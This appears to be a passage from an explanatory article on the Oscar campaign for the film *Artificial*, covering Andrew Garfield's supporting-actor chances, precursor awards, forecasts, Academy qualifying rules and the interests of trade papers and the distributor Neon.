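The Gothams are a poor guide to the Oscars. Coyle (2026), in *'The Invite' and John Malkovich win at Gotham Awards*, noted that they favour independent and international films and come too early for many late releases. *Artificial*'s poor showing with the other two groups is harder to explain, because both are based in New York, where the film premiered in October, and both often honour films that open at Christmas. The National Board of Review also left it off its lists of the year's top films and top independent films (Cinemagia, *National Board Of Review 2026*, 2026).

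The New York critics gave best film to the documentary about Elizabeth Holmes, according to Cinemagia's *New York Film Critics Circle Awards 2026* (2026), so voters were not tired of films about technology leaders. *Project Hail Mary*, which won the National Board of Review's top prize, comes from Amazon MGM, the studio that dropped *Artificial*. *‘Project Hail Mary,’ John Malkovich, Sandra Hüller Win National Board of Review* (Ramsay, 2026) quotes the board's president calling the film "fun, enthralling, and full of hope and heart", a description few critics would apply to Guadagnino's film.

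Garfield can still win the Oscar without these prizes. For films released from 2021 to 2024, the New York critics picked the eventual Oscar winner for supporting actor twice, and the National Board of Review did so once. Troy Kotsur and Robert Downey Jr. won the Oscar without either award.

Garfield is due to receive one honour for *Artificial*, the Palm Springs film festival's Spotlight Award, Actor, as Norica P. (2026) reported on 13 November in *Andrew Garfield to Receive Spotlight Award, Actor, for ‘Artificial’*. The festival announces its honourees in advance and invites them to a gala, so the award shows that the organisers think he is a contender, but not that he beat other actors.

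The Golden Globe nominations came out on 7 December. Christopher Nolan's *The Odyssey* led with nine. It had also broken records in the Critics Choice nominations the week before, according to *Golden Globes 2027 Nominees* (Mills, 2026). *The Invite* and the Spanish film *La Bola Negra* had seven each and *The Debut* had six, according to *The Biggest Snubs & Surprises From the 2027 Golden Globe Nominations* (Valentine, 2026). *Artificial* was not among these four films, though even one or two nominations would help a campaign built around its actors.

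### What the forecasters expect

Forecasters are much more optimistic about Garfield than the early prizes suggest. In September he was outside the predicted top five for best supporting actor, with Paul Giamatti and Sam Rockwell leading. By 25 November Variety predicted he would win, according to Lainey. Forecasters also expected *Artificial* to be nominated for best picture, as it had entered their top ten for the category's ten nominations.

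These rankings predate all the results in the table, and most Academy members had probably not seen the film by then. Garfield's rise is still informative, because the September rankings came before the world premiere, when forecasters had little to judge except the cast and the subject, and he moved up after critics had seen his performance.

Garfield's main rivals, Giamatti and Rockwell, are both in strong films. Giamatti is in *The Debut*, directed by Jesse Eisenberg, who played Zuckerberg opposite Garfield in *The Social Network* sixteen years earlier. Rockwell is in *Wild Horse Nine*, but his co-star Buscemi has already won one of the prizes Rockwell might have hoped for. John Leguizamo is also a contender after his Golden Globe nomination for *The Odyssey*.

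Borisov faces a harder contest. Coyle called Malkovich an Oscar front-runner even before his second prize, and Turturro and Matt Damon are also contenders. Lainey's account of the forecasts does not mention Borisov, although some reviewers thought he was the best reason to see the film.

### Why Christmas Day

To compete at the Oscars in March 2027, a film has to open in American cinemas by the end of 2026. Under the Academy's recent rules, it must play to paying audiences for at least seven consecutive days in at least one of six metropolitan areas that include Los Angeles and New York. Festival screenings don't count. A film that opens on 25 December can complete its seven days on 31 December.

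To qualify for best picture, the film must also play for a week in ten of the 50 largest American markets within 45 days of opening. Neon's poster lists "select theaters" on Christmas Day and "everywhere" on 8 January, which should easily meet that requirement.

The late opening also keeps the film fresh in voters' minds and lets Neon advertise any nominations while it is still in cinemas, but it gives voters less time to see the film. Neon has been holding private showings, including a screening and lunch in New York on 20 November that Garfield, Barbaro, Guadagnino and Rich attended.

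The Golden Globes are on 10 January, according to The A.V. Club's *All of the nominees at the 2027 Golden Globes*, two days after the film's wide opening. The Oscar nominations are due later that month, and the ceremony is on 14 March.

### Who gains from Oscar talk

Speculation about Garfield's awards chances began within hours of the premiere. Cierro's article of 6 October quoted Matt Neglia, who runs an awards site, and Clayton Davis, who compiles Variety's Oscar predictions. Both may well have been sincere, but they depend on readers' interest in the race, and a new contender gives them something to write about for five months.

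Trade papers have a more direct interest, because studios buy "for your consideration" advertisements in them to reach voters. The A.V. Club's *The biggest snubs and surprises from the 2027 Golden Globe nominations* noted that the company behind the Globes also owns trade papers. Variety is one of them. A studio is more likely to pay for a campaign when its film seems to have a chance, so a paper that publishes forecasts can profit from a crowded race. But forecasters lose credibility if they are often wrong, and nothing suggests that Neon influenced Variety's ranking.

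Neon gains the most. It advertised the November poster as "Art made by humans" and named the artists, a message that should appeal to Academy members who worry about AI. Actors are the Academy's largest branch, and AI was one of the main issues in the 2023 American actors' strike. The cost of the campaign is not public. Forecasts and festival honours are free advertising for a film that most people cannot see until 8 January. If this publicity sells tickets in January, Neon will benefit whether or not Garfield wins in March.
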